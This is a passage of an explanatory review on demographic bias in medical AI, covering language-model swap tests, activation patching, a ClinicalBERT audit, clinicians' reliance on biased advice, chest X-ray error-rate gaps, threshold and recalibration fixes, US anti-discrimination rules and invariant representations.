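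- **Radiology cases.** *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases. Basic prompts produced ten significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and step-by-step reasoning produced none.
- **Dental X-rays.** *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a slightly better prognosis than men, by 0.043 on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex.

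The radiology result conflicts with the triage study, in which step-by-step reasoning increased the share of changed ratings in four of the five models, so a prompt that helps with one task may do harm in another.

Social circumstances may now affect models' recommendations more than race does. Young and Matthews describe a triage study that checked models' decisions against what happened to the patients. A history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. These tests cover different tasks and patient backgrounds from the 2025 study, so they don't show whether the sixfold gap in mental health referrals has disappeared.

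Researchers also disagree about whether newer models have lost these biases or whether the biases are only masked. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* concludes that safety training masks biased associations, which can still affect decisions. If the bias were suppressed only when a prompt mentions race, it should return when a name implies race instead. The pain study tested this and found no sign of it, but it used a fixed answer format and short prompts, which give a model far fewer cues than a long hospital record.

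### Changing gender and race inside a model

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) changed the demographic signal inside OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model, rather than changing the prompt as swap tests do. They first asked the model to describe typical patients with various diseases. Of the patients it described with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% in reality. Of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 69% were Black, compared with about 38% in reality.

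To find where the model represents gender, they used activation patching, which copies numbers from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and save the output of the MLP, a small network within each layer, at the word "Male".
2. Ask the model to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis.
3. While it processes this request, replace the MLP's output at one piece of the text with the saved numbers from the same layer.
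4. Measure how much more likely the model is to write "Male".
5. Repeat this for each layer and each piece of the text.

They scored each replacement with

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p),

where p is the probability of "Male" before patching and p* is the probability afterwards. If patching raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.47/0.94, or 0.5. A score of 1 means that the model is certain to write "Male".

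Gender was highly localised in the model, with the strongest effect at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name. Copying the activations at their original strength didn't change the patient's gender, but doubling them made the model describe every patient with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis as male, with little effect on the quality of the text. Activations from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer worked as well as those from "Male". With a stronger multiplier, copying activations also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nursing.

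Information about race was more distributed than information about gender. Patching had an effect in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20, but patching any single layer changed the patient's race less reliably than patching layer 18 changed gender. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better.

Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether these signals affect clinical answers. They took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety, replaced gendered words with "patient", and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. This time they patched the numbers passed between layers at the end of the prompt. Patching in "Female" instead of "Male" raised the share of patients judged to be at risk by 3.5 percentage points. Patching in "Black" instead of "White" raised it by about 8 points, although the effect varied considerably with the wording of the question. Stating the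 patient's demographics in the prompt gave differences of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race.

They also asked for a ranked list of possible diagnoses, using one case to test the effect of gender and another to test the effect of race. The average position of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between men and women and by 0.08 places between Black and White patients. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and each came from a single case.

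Patching can show that changing a demographic signal changes the model's answer, which a probe can't. But doubling the signal may put the model in a state that no ordinary hospital note would produce. The higher risk of depression for women isn't necessarily bias, since doctors diagnose it more often in women.

Later reasoning models still exaggerate the link between disease and demographics when they invent patients. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* found that o3-mini misrepresented race in 78% of the conditions tested and DeepSeek-R1 in 89%, compared with 67% for GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning described diseases as more prevalent in certain groups but didn't use actual rates. This exaggeration could distort teaching cases, but the results don't show how the models would treat a patient whose details they are given.

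### What ClinicalBERT's word predictions show

ClinicalBERT is an older language model that learned from the hospital notes in MIMIC-III by predicting missing words. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, took 98 sentences from those notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and hid one word. For words about behaviour and cooperation, the audit measured

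shift = log P(word | group) − log P(word | White male).

A positive shift means the word becomes more likely for that group. "Agitated" became less likely for Black patients and more likely for Hispanic and Asian men. In a similar comparison, "requested" and "agreed" were less likely for Black patients than for White men.

Soetan then checked whether these shifts matched word frequencies in the notes. "Refused" appeared about twice as often in notes on Black patients as in those on White patients (15.4 vs. 7.8 times per 10,000 words), yet ClinicalBERT gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant shifts went in the opposite direction to the notes, and concludes that most of the bias comes from the model rather than the notes.

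The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper's tables list 17 significant shifts, not 32. The word rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests a sample of only about 2,100 words, in which "refused" and "agitated" never appeared. Soetan also calls a shift in the opposite direction "bias amplification", but if the notes use "refused" more often for Black patients and the model predicts it less often, the model has reversed the pattern in the notes.

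The audit shows that a demographic description can change which words ClinicalBERT predicts, but it can't show that any patient would get different care. A hospital would normally use ClinicalBERT's representations to predict something else, such as whether a patient will return, and that prediction may not depend on these associations. Checking whether it does would require a swap test on the finished system.

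### Do clinicians follow biased advice?

Biased advice harms patients only if someone acts on it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to test whether people follow such advice. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might become violent.

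The researchers randomly varied whether the man was White or African-American and whether the summary described him as Muslim. One group of participants received no advice. The other four received advice from either a biased or an unbiased language model. The advice was either a recommendation of what to do ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag that only warned of a risk of violence. The biased model, which the researchers created by training GPT-2 on just 2,000 short sentences, was much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American or Muslim men.

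The table gives the odds of calling the police for African-American men compared with White men, and for Muslim men compared with men whose religion the summary didn't mention. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Advice | African-American: clinicians | African-American: non-experts | Muslim: clinicians | Muslim: non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.72 |
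| Biased flag | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced significant differences, and medical experience did little to protect clinicians from their influence. The estimates are imprecise because each group had only about 80 to 100 clinicians. For African-American men, the plausible range for clinicians was 1.06 to 2.25 with biased recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with biased flags, so the ranges overlap.

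The evidence is clearer that people follow recommendations more than flags. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.8 times as high as when it didn't. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, the odds hardly changed (odds ratio 0.87). But flags also weakened the influence of good advice from the unbiased model, after which clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.7 times as high with a recommendation and 1.6 times as high with a flag.

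Participants showed no significant bias when they had no advice, but the summaries stated race explicitly, which may have made them careful. A name, voice or photograph might have produced a different result. Choosing between police and medical help also differs from most treatment decisions, although hospital staff make a similar choice when they decide whether to restrain a patient or call security.

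A newer trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), tested how ordinary advice from GPT-4 affected the decisions of 50 US physicians. Each physician watched a video of an actor with chest pain. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care, then could change their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice. Their average score rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the advice helped both groups about equally. GPT-4 also gave similar advice when the researchers varied the patient's race and gender in their own prompts. The trial therefore shows that physicians will change their decisions in response to a language model's advice, but not whether they would notice biased advice.

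## Why do error rates differ between groups, and can thresholds correct them?

A disease model can make more errors in one group because it is worse at ranking ill patients above healthy ones in that group. It can also rank patients equally well in every group but give everyone in one group higher scores, so that a shared threshold produces different error rates. Changing the threshold can correct a shift in scores, but correcting poor ranking requires a better model or better data. In chest X-ray models, differences in error rates between racial groups appear to come mainly from shifted scores, although there may also be smaller differences in ranking.

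### Ranking errors and threshold errors

Suppose a model's scores for healthy patients in group A follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1), and its scores for ill patients follow N(2,1). In group B, all scores are 0.5 higher. In group C, healthy patients score the same as in group A, but ill patients follow N(1,1). For curves like these,

AUROC = Φ((mean score of the ill − mean score of the healthy) / √2),

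where Φ gives the share of N(0,1) below a value. The model flags everyone who scores 1 or more.

| Group | Healthy scores | Ill scores | AUROC | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | N(0,1) | N(2,1) | 0.92 | 16% | 84% |
| B | N(0.5,1) | N(2.5,1) | 0.92 | 31% | 93% |
| C | N(0,1) | N(1,1) | 0.76 | 16% | 50% |

Raising the threshold for group B to 1.5 gives it the same error rates as group A. No threshold gives group C those error rates. Lowering its threshold to 0 raises sensitivity to 84% but also raises the false positive rate to 50%.

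Group B has more false alarms than group A but fewer missed cases. A difference in false positive rates therefore doesn't show which group the model serves worse.

### The underdiagnosis studies

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models more often missed disease in patients who were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid. They measured underdiagnosis as the share of X-rays labelled "No Finding" by a model among those with at least one finding. When patients were grouped by both race and sex, the highest and lowest rates in MIMIC-CXR differed by 12.2 percentage points. Lotfinia and colleagues later calculated that chance would produce a gap of about 1.7 points in groups of that size. Their correction for patients with several X-rays would raise this to about 3.6 points, still far below the observed gap.

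Two replies in 2022 questioned the cause of such gaps. Bernhardt and colleagues pointed to differences between groups in disease rates and label quality, and Mukherjee and colleagues argued that researchers must account for confounding before they attribute a gap to group membership. Glocker and colleagues then found that a model's AUROC differed by only 0.01 or 0.02 between racial groups, but its error rates at a shared threshold differed more. This was evidence that scores shifted between groups, but it came from one type of model and two labels.

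### Gaps that arise by chance

Researchers often summarise differences between groups as

gap = best group's result − worst group's result.

The gap between the highest and lowest group AUROC can't be negative, so random variation makes it positive even when a model works equally well for every group. If four groups have the same true AUROC and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the expected gap is about 0.04. With two groups, it is about 0.02.

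Small groups make the problem worse. The standard error of an AUROC of A can be as high as

√(A(1 − A) / n),

where n is the number of independent images with the finding or without it, whichever is smaller. For an AUROC of 0.8, the limit is 0.02 when n is 400 and 0.08 when n is 25.

Lotfinia and colleagues estimated the chance gap by drawing 1,000 random samples of the test patients, with replacement, and recording how much each group's result changed from its value in the full data. The chance gap in a sample is the largest change minus the smallest. Suppose two groups have AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.76 in the full data, and 0.81 and 0.79 in one sample. The changes are 0.01 and 0.03, so the chance gap is 0.02, while the observed gap is 0.04. The p-value is roughly the share of samples in which the chance gap is at least as large as the observed gap.

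The researchers sampled patients instead of images because a model often repeats the same error on every image of a patient. To measure the effect of repeated images, they shuffled race labels among patients, so that any gap between racial groups came from chance. A sound test should then give p < 0.05 about 5% of the time. The test for a gap in false positive rates did so 5% of the time when they sampled patients, but 52% of the time when they treated each image as independent. For AUROC, the figures were 6% and 13%.

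### A comparison of 133 models

Lotfinia and colleagues applied this test to 133 models, using 702,206 images from ten datasets. Each model is a logistic regression on the output of one of 13 public encoders, which were kept frozen. 117 models each detect one of 13 findings on chest X-rays, eight classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, and eight detect glaucoma in retinal images. The researchers gave each model one threshold for all patients, chosen to detect 80% of positive images in a separate validation set.

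The table shows the racial gaps for the 117 X-ray models. "Significant" means significant after correction for the number of models tested.

| Test patients | Median AUROC gap (expected by chance) | Models with a significant AUROC gap | Median gap in false positive rate (expected by chance) | Models with a significant gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals | 0.059 (0.035) | 40 | 0.210 (0.030) | 117 |
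| Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0 | 0.118 (0.038) | 107 |
| Stanford (CheXpert) | 0.034 (0.033) | 0 | 0.059 (0.029) | 54 |

Within each hospital, no model's AUROC differed significantly by race, but many models' false positive rates did. The typical gap in Boston was 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding.

Combining data from different hospitals inflated the gap in false positive rates. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and about three quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so comparing these two groups partly compares the hospitals. In the combined data, one X-ray model for detecting air trapped around the lung had a false positive rate of 34% for Asian patients and 11% for Hispanic patients.

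Hospital mix explains less of the change in AUROC, because the median AUROC gap was as large in Boston alone as in the combined data. The gap expected by chance was larger in Boston because the groups were smaller, which helps explain why none of the 117 gaps was significant there.

If group scores differ by a uniform shift, sensitivity should differ too, but neither hospital had a significant racial gap in sensitivity. Most findings appear in a minority of X-rays, so estimates of sensitivity are less precise than estimates of false positive rates. The order of the groups is still consistent with a shift. In Boston, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. At Stanford, this happened in 48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance.

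Among Boston patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, and median sensitivity was 50% and 70%, respectively. Young Hispanic patients therefore had fewer false alarms but more missed findings, which is consistent with the earlier research on underdiagnosis.

The results for other attributes varied:

- **Age.** Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, and false positive rates in 116. Thresholds alone can't correct the age gaps in ranking.
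- **Sex.** AUROC differed significantly at only one of five test sites, a Spanish hospital, where it did so in 8 of 54 models. Seven of the eight detect an enlarged heart and worked better for women. False positive rates differed significantly in many models at four of the five sites.
- **Insurance.** Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of X-rays from Medicare patients but only 28% of those from Medicaid patients. When the researchers compared patients of similar ages, no gap in AUROC was significant, and only 18 models still had a significant gap in false positive rates.

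The skin and retinal models had no statistically significant gaps by skin type, race or ethnicity in any measure. But those groups were small (the retinal test set had 104 Hispanic patients), and an AUROC gap typically had to exceed 0.07 to 0.10 to be significant.

Lotfinia and colleagues also reanalysed nine published studies and found that at most one of 34 AUROC gaps between groups was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rates. This pattern is not unique to AI, because one of the studies had also tested dermatologists, and their sensitivity and false positive rates differed significantly between groups while their AUROC did not.

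### Changing the encoder's training

To see whether a different encoder would remove the gaps, Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 X-ray models, using 22 encoders they had trained themselves and one with random weights. None of these models had a significant racial gap in AUROC at either hospital. The table shows the gap in false positive rates, averaged over the two hospitals.

| Training of the encoder | Models with a significant gap | Median gap |
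|---|---|---|
| Public encoders | 114 of 117 | 0.092 |
| MIMIC-CXR, original mix of patients | 146 of 156 | 0.089 |
| MIMIC-CXR, equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category | 75 of 78 | 0.096 |
| Reports with demographic terms deleted | 25 of 26 | 0.092 |
| Reports that always state race, sex and age | 26 of 26 | 0.102 |
| None (random weights) | 13 of 13 | 0.093 |

Neither balancing the encoder's training data by race nor removing demographic terms from the reports closed the gap. But this doesn't prove that the models ignored race. The researchers trained every head on the hospitals' labels, and even an untrained encoder passes on some racial information from the pixels, as Glocker and colleagues had shown with probes.

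The training method affected the size of the gap. Lotfinia and colleagues compared encoders trained by matching X-rays to reports with encoders trained in other ways. Across the combined test patients, they found 54 significant differences in the gap, and in 51 of them the gap was smaller with report matching.

### The conflicting AUROC gap of 0.069

Kim and colleagues reported an average racial gap in AUROC of 0.069 in the same Boston collection, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.183. They describe the gap as robust because the interval excludes zero, but an interval built from resampled best-minus-worst gaps would usually exclude zero even if the model worked equally well for every group, because such gaps can't be negative. They did not estimate the gap expected by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar median gap in Boston, 0.060, and estimated that chance alone would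 produce a gap of 0.046.

Kim and colleagues used data from one hospital, so differences between hospitals can't explain the gap they found, but small sample sizes probably explain part of it. They included any racial group with at least 30 images and left out X-rays whose reports didn't mention the finding. For collapsed lung tissue, 97% of the remaining X-rays were positive. A group with 30 images would have only about one negative image, and its AUROC would depend almost entirely on that image. The encoder CheXzero had its largest racial gap (0.122) for this finding.

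Average AUROC over all findings was similar across racial groups, so no group had consistently poor results. Real gaps for particular findings could still exist and cancel out in the average.

The test that Lotfinia and colleagues used could also miss real gaps. In Boston, an AUROC gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. To check the test's power, they shuffled the race labels and then added random noise to the scores of the smallest racial group. The test detected the resulting gap 25% of the time when the median gap was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078. The two studies are therefore compatible. Racial gaps in false positive rates are well established at these hospitals, while gaps in ranking may be small or absent.

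### Why scores shift

Lotfinia and colleagues did not identify the cause of the shifts. Age, hospital and the direction of the X-ray beam explain only part of them. When the researchers compared patients with the same hospital, age band and beam direction, the racial gap in false positive rates remained significant in 88 of the 117 models.

Incomplete reports are another possible cause. The researchers treated a finding as absent if the radiologist's report didn't mention it, so some correct detections may count as false alarms. This would happen more often in groups with less complete reports.

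A shift can also reflect a real difference in disease rates. In group A of the worked example, a score of 1 is equally common among ill and healthy patients, so if 10% of the group is ill, a patient with that score has a 10% risk. In group B, a score of 1 is 2.7 times as common among healthy patients as among ill ones. If 10% of group B is ill too, a patient with that score has a risk of only 3.9%. If 23% of group B is ill, the risk is 10%, the same as in group A, and group B's higher scores are justified.

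Disease rates differ between racial groups in the hospital data. Kim and colleagues found gaps of up to 20 percentage points in how often a finding was positive. A hospital that wants to correct a shift therefore needs to know each group's disease rate as well as the model's error rates.

### Thresholds for each group

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most direct way to equalise error rates, and it doesn't require retraining. Hardt, Price and Srebro described this approach in 2016. If the groups' scores differ only by a shift, one threshold per group equalises both sensitivity and the false positive rate. If the model ranks patients worse in one group, as in group C, no threshold can give that group the same error rates as group A. Equalising both rates would then mean making decisions in group A worse, for example by replacing some of them with random choices.

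Different ways of equalizing error rates can have very different clinical consequences. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and 100 in each group are ill. Raising group B's threshold from 1 to 1.5 equalizes the rates and avoids about 135 false alarms, but misses 9 more ill patients. Lowering group A's threshold from 1 to 0.5 also equalizes the rates, but finds 9 more ill patients and causes 135 more false alarms. The better choice depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary scan or treatment.

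Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining thresholds before retraining a model, but they did not test any method of changing them. Their results suggest that changing thresholds could correct racial gaps, but do not show that it would work on new patients.

Threshold corrections are unreliable for small groups. With 40 ill patients in a group, an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The right threshold may also change between hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new datasets.

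### Recalibration

Recalibration converts scores into risks that match how often the disease occurs. A common method fits

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β))

separately for each group, where s is the original score and α and β are constants. As long as α is positive, each group's AUROC stays the same.

In the worked example, where 10% of each group is ill, recalibration gives α = 2 in both groups, with β = −4.2 in group A and −5.2 in group B. A hospital that flags everyone with a risk of at least 10% would use score thresholds of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B, which equalises their error rates.

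If 23% of group B is ill, β is −4.2 in both groups and recalibration changes nothing, so the false positive rates stay at 16% in group A and 31% in group B. Equalising them would mean flagging patients in group A at a risk of 10% but patients in group B only at 23%. A patient with a 15% risk would then get a follow-up in group A but not in group B. A hospital that wants to treat patients with equal risk alike should recalibrate, even if error rates remain unequal. Setting a separate threshold for each group prioritises equal error rates instead.

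### Thresholds for each X-ray view

Another option is to set thresholds by X-ray view (front-to-back or back-to-front), which often depends on whether the patient can stand. In 2024, Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each view. This doesn't require the patient's race, because the X-ray file usually records the view.

Setting a separate threshold for each view can correct only the part of a gap that comes from differences in how staff take the images. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients with the same view at the same hospital, 102 of 117 models still had a significant racial gap in false positive rates. Those gaps would probably remain, because all racial groups within a view would have the same threshold.

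### The need for group labels

Group-specific thresholds and recalibration require knowing the patient's group for every prediction. Because recorded race is unreliable, a hospital would need rules for missing or conflicting entries and for patients who belong to more than one category. An error in the recorded group could also change whether the model flags a patient, even though the X-ray is the same.

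If a patient's race is not recorded, a model could infer it from the image, but its mistakes would put some patients under the wrong threshold. Measuring error rates by race also requires race labels, but a hospital can measure them later on a sample of records, without using race in each patient's care.

### The US rule on decision tools

Race-based thresholds also raise legal questions in the United States. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that this covers any provider that receives Medicare payments.

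A 2024 regulation applies the law to patient care decision support tools. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025) gives May 1, 2025, as the date when the prohibition on discriminatory use took effect. The text, 45 CFR 92.210, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) and imposes three duties on hospitals and other covered organisations:

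- They must not discriminate through their use of decision tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The regulation doesn't mention thresholds or ban race as an input. According to a letter from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the regulation doesn't require particular steps for identifying the risk.

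If a tool uses recorded race to choose a threshold, race is one of its inputs, so the duties to identify such tools and reduce their risk of discrimination apply. Those two duties may not cover an X-ray model that receives only pixels, even if its encoder reveals race and its error rates differ between groups. The general ban on discrimination would still apply. DLA Piper noted that the rule doesn't directly address implicit bias, which the firm considers a major source of bias in medical AI.

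The regulation appears to remain in force in December 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. Section 92.210 was not among those parts, and a June 2 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the other provisions still applied.

A separate change has made the legal status of race-based thresholds less certain. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. HHS will still consider statistical disparities evidence of intentional discrimination.

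LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports that the change also removed a provision that allowed organisations to give race special consideration when a group was not adequately served. It notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so the rule on decision tools was not repealed. But a hospital that set a lower threshold for Black patients to reduce missed disease could no longer rely on the removed provision. It is unclear whether Section 1557 would permit such a threshold.

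HHS still enforces both laws. In September 2026, it announced that it had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 in admissions at Duke University's medical school (HHS, 2026), though that case didn't concern clinical tools. Thresholds based on X-ray view or hospital carry less legal risk because they don't use the patient's race.

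## Would a representation without demographic information be fair?

A representation that contained no information about a patient's age, sex or race would not necessarily be fair. If a disease is more common in one group than in another, removing all information about the group forces a model to make avoidable errors. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and concludes that encoding a demographic attribute is not unfair in itself. In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues replaced that paper with a version that has formal proofs and new experiments. The argument depends on why the groups differ, which is often disputed.

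### Two kinds of invariance

Let Z be the representation, A the patient's group and Y the diagnosis (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). Marginal invariance requires Z to have the same distribution in every group:

p(z | a) = p(z) for every group a.

Even the best possible probe would then score 0.5. Class-conditional invariance requires equal distributions only among patients with the same diagnosis:

p(z | y, a) = p(z | y) for every group a and diagnosis y.

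If the head receives only Z and the hospital uses one threshold for everyone, each condition implies a standard fairness criterion. Under marginal invariance, the head's scores have the same distribution in every group, so it flags the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Under class-conditional invariance, the scores have the same distribution across groups among ill patients and, separately, among healthy patients. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are then the same in every group, which is equalized odds.

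A representation can meet the second condition and still reveal a patient's group, because a correct diagnosis is a clue to the group when the disease is more common in one group than another. Petersen and colleagues simulated patients with several diseases whose rates differed between two groups. They could predict a patient's group from the correct diagnoses alone, and the predictions became more accurate as the number of diseases grew.

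### Zhao and Gordon's bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated a minimum cost for demographic parity. If a model flags the same share of two groups, then

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |prevalence in A − prevalence in B|.

If 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, and a model flags the same share of each group, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients and the model flags 20% of each. Group A has 300 ill patients but only 200 flags, so the model misses at least 100 of them. Group B has 100 ill patients, so at least 100 of its 200 flags are false alarms. Each group has an error rate of at least 10%, even if the model ranks every ill patient above every healthy one.

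Flagging a different share can't reduce the total. The table gives the lowest possible error rates.

| Share flagged in each group | Group A (30% ill) | Group B (10% ill) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

Within a group, the error rate is at least the difference between the share of patients flagged and the share who are ill, because only errors can make those shares differ. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, and the same share f of each group is flagged, the two error rates are at least |0.30 − f| and |f − 0.10|. These add up to at least 0.20 for any f.

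The overall error rate can hide this harm. If group A makes up 95% of patients, group B makes up the other 5%, and the model flags 30% of each group, the overall error rate could be as low as 1%. All of those errors would be in group B, where 20% of patients would get a wrong result.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) contrasts demographic parity with accuracy parity, which requires equal overall error rates across groups and which a perfect model always satisfies. The model that flags 20% of each group also satisfies accuracy parity, but its errors are all missed cases in group A and all false alarms in group B. It fails equalized odds because its sensitivity is 67% in group A and 100% in group B.

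In many real models, the two groups' error rates already add up to well above this lower bound. In the MIMIC-CXR sample that Glocker and colleagues used, the share of X-rays with fluid around the lungs differed by 11 percentage points between White and Black patients, so the bound is 11 points. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% is wrong for 20% of patients in each group, which adds up to 40 points. The bound therefore doesn't prove that demographic parity would make such a model worse. It matters most when a model is accurate or prevalence differs greatly between groups, as with breast cancer in women and men.

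### The conflict with calibration

Class-conditional invariance avoids this bound because it lets the model flag more patients in the group with more disease. But the same score then corresponds to different risks in the two groups. Suppose again that each group has 1,000 patients, and that the model gives a high score to 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients in both groups.

| Score | Ill patients in group A | Ill patients in group B |
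|---|---|---|
| High | 240 of 310 (77%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |
| Low | 60 of 690 (9%) | 20 of 830 (2%) |

No single risk attached to the high score can be right for both groups. In general, for a patient with score s,

odds of illness = [p(s | ill) / p(s | healthy)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)].

The odds that a patient with a given score is ill equal the score's likelihood ratio (how much more common the score is among ill patients than healthy ones) multiplied by the overall odds of illness in the patient's group. Class-conditional invariance makes the likelihood ratio the same in both groups, but the overall odds of illness still differ. The same score therefore corresponds to different risks in the two groups, and the model can be calibrated in both only if every score identifies patients as ill or healthy with certainty.

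Marginal invariance also rules out calibration by group when prevalence differs. If prevalence is 30% in group A and 10% in group B, calibrated scores must average 30% in A and 10% in B, but marginal invariance makes the average score the same in both groups.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that a representation with both kinds of invariance cannot help predict illness. Under class-conditional invariance, Z has the same distribution p₁ among ill patients in both groups, and the same distribution p₀ among healthy patients in both groups. Z is therefore distributed as 0.3p₁ + 0.7p₀ in group A and as 0.1p₁ + 0.9p₀ in group B. Marginal invariance makes these two mixtures equal, which is possible only if p₁ = p₀, and Z then carries no information about whether a patient is ill.

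They also show how much unfairness a useful model must allow. For a yes-or-no decision,

|sensitivity − false positive rate| ≤ (gap in share flagged + largest gap in error rates) / |difference in prevalence|,

where the gap in error rates is the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and the false positive rate. The model in the table has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so the two gaps must add up to at least 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 points. It flags 31% of group A and 17% of group B, a gap of exactly 14 points, and has no gap in error rates.

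A hospital that only wants equal error rates doesn't need an invariant representation. Petersen and colleagues point out that groups can have equal error rates at the chosen threshold even when their score distributions differ, and this is sometimes possible with calibrated scores.

### Differences in severity and subtype

A diagnosis such as pneumonia covers mild and severe cases, and sometimes several subtypes. If the mix differs between demographic groups, class-conditional invariance requires the representation to leave out that difference.

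Suppose severity runs from 0 to 10. Among ill patients, it is spread evenly from 2 to 6 in group A and from 4 to 8 in group B. An encoder could give the two groups' representations the same distribution by recording each patient's rank within their group. A patient from group A with a severity of 4 and a patient from group B with a severity of 6 would have the same representation, because both are in the middle of their groups. A head that uses the representation to choose patients for intensive care would underestimate how ill patients in group B are.

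The same encoder treats similar patients differently. Two patients with a severity of 5 would get different representations if they belonged to different groups, because the one in group A is sicker than 75% of the ill patients in that group, while the one in group B is sicker than only 25% of the ill patients in theirs. To produce these representations, the encoder has to infer each patient's group from the image. Among ill patients, the final representation might contain no information about the group, even though the encoder used the group to produce it.

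An encoder could instead discard all information about severity. That would treat the two patients alike, but no prediction head could distinguish mild cases from severe ones.

Image quality raises a similar problem. Breast tissue or body fat can obscure part of an X-ray, making disease harder to detect in some groups. A good model should be less certain about those patients, but class-conditional invariance requires its scores to have the same distribution in every group.

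### Changing only the patient's group

Petersen and colleagues argue that people who worry about encoded demographics mostly want to prevent a model from treating patients with the same illness differently because of their race or sex. Counterfactual invariance expresses this more directly. It requires

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)),

where f is the model and X(a) is the image that the patient would have had as a member of group a. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) developed the idea for machine learning in general. When the attribute is demographic, the requirement corresponds to counterfactual fairness, the standard that Wang and colleagues used to judge treatment policies. Unlike marginal invariance, counterfactual invariance allows a model to flag more patients in a group that has more disease.

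It is difficult to decide what the counterfactual image X(a′) should look like. Sex can affect a chest X-ray through torso shape, breast tissue, organ size and the way a disease appears. If researchers change all of these, a woman's X-ray becomes a typical man's X-ray. Requiring the same prediction for both can then amount to equalized odds for the model's scores, which brings back the conflict with calibration. If researchers change only some of them, they have to decide which ones and need a correct causal model of how each affects the image. For example, it is unclear whether body mass index should change along with the patient's sex. Petersen and colleagues knew of no medical imaging study that had made a model invariant to only some of these effects.

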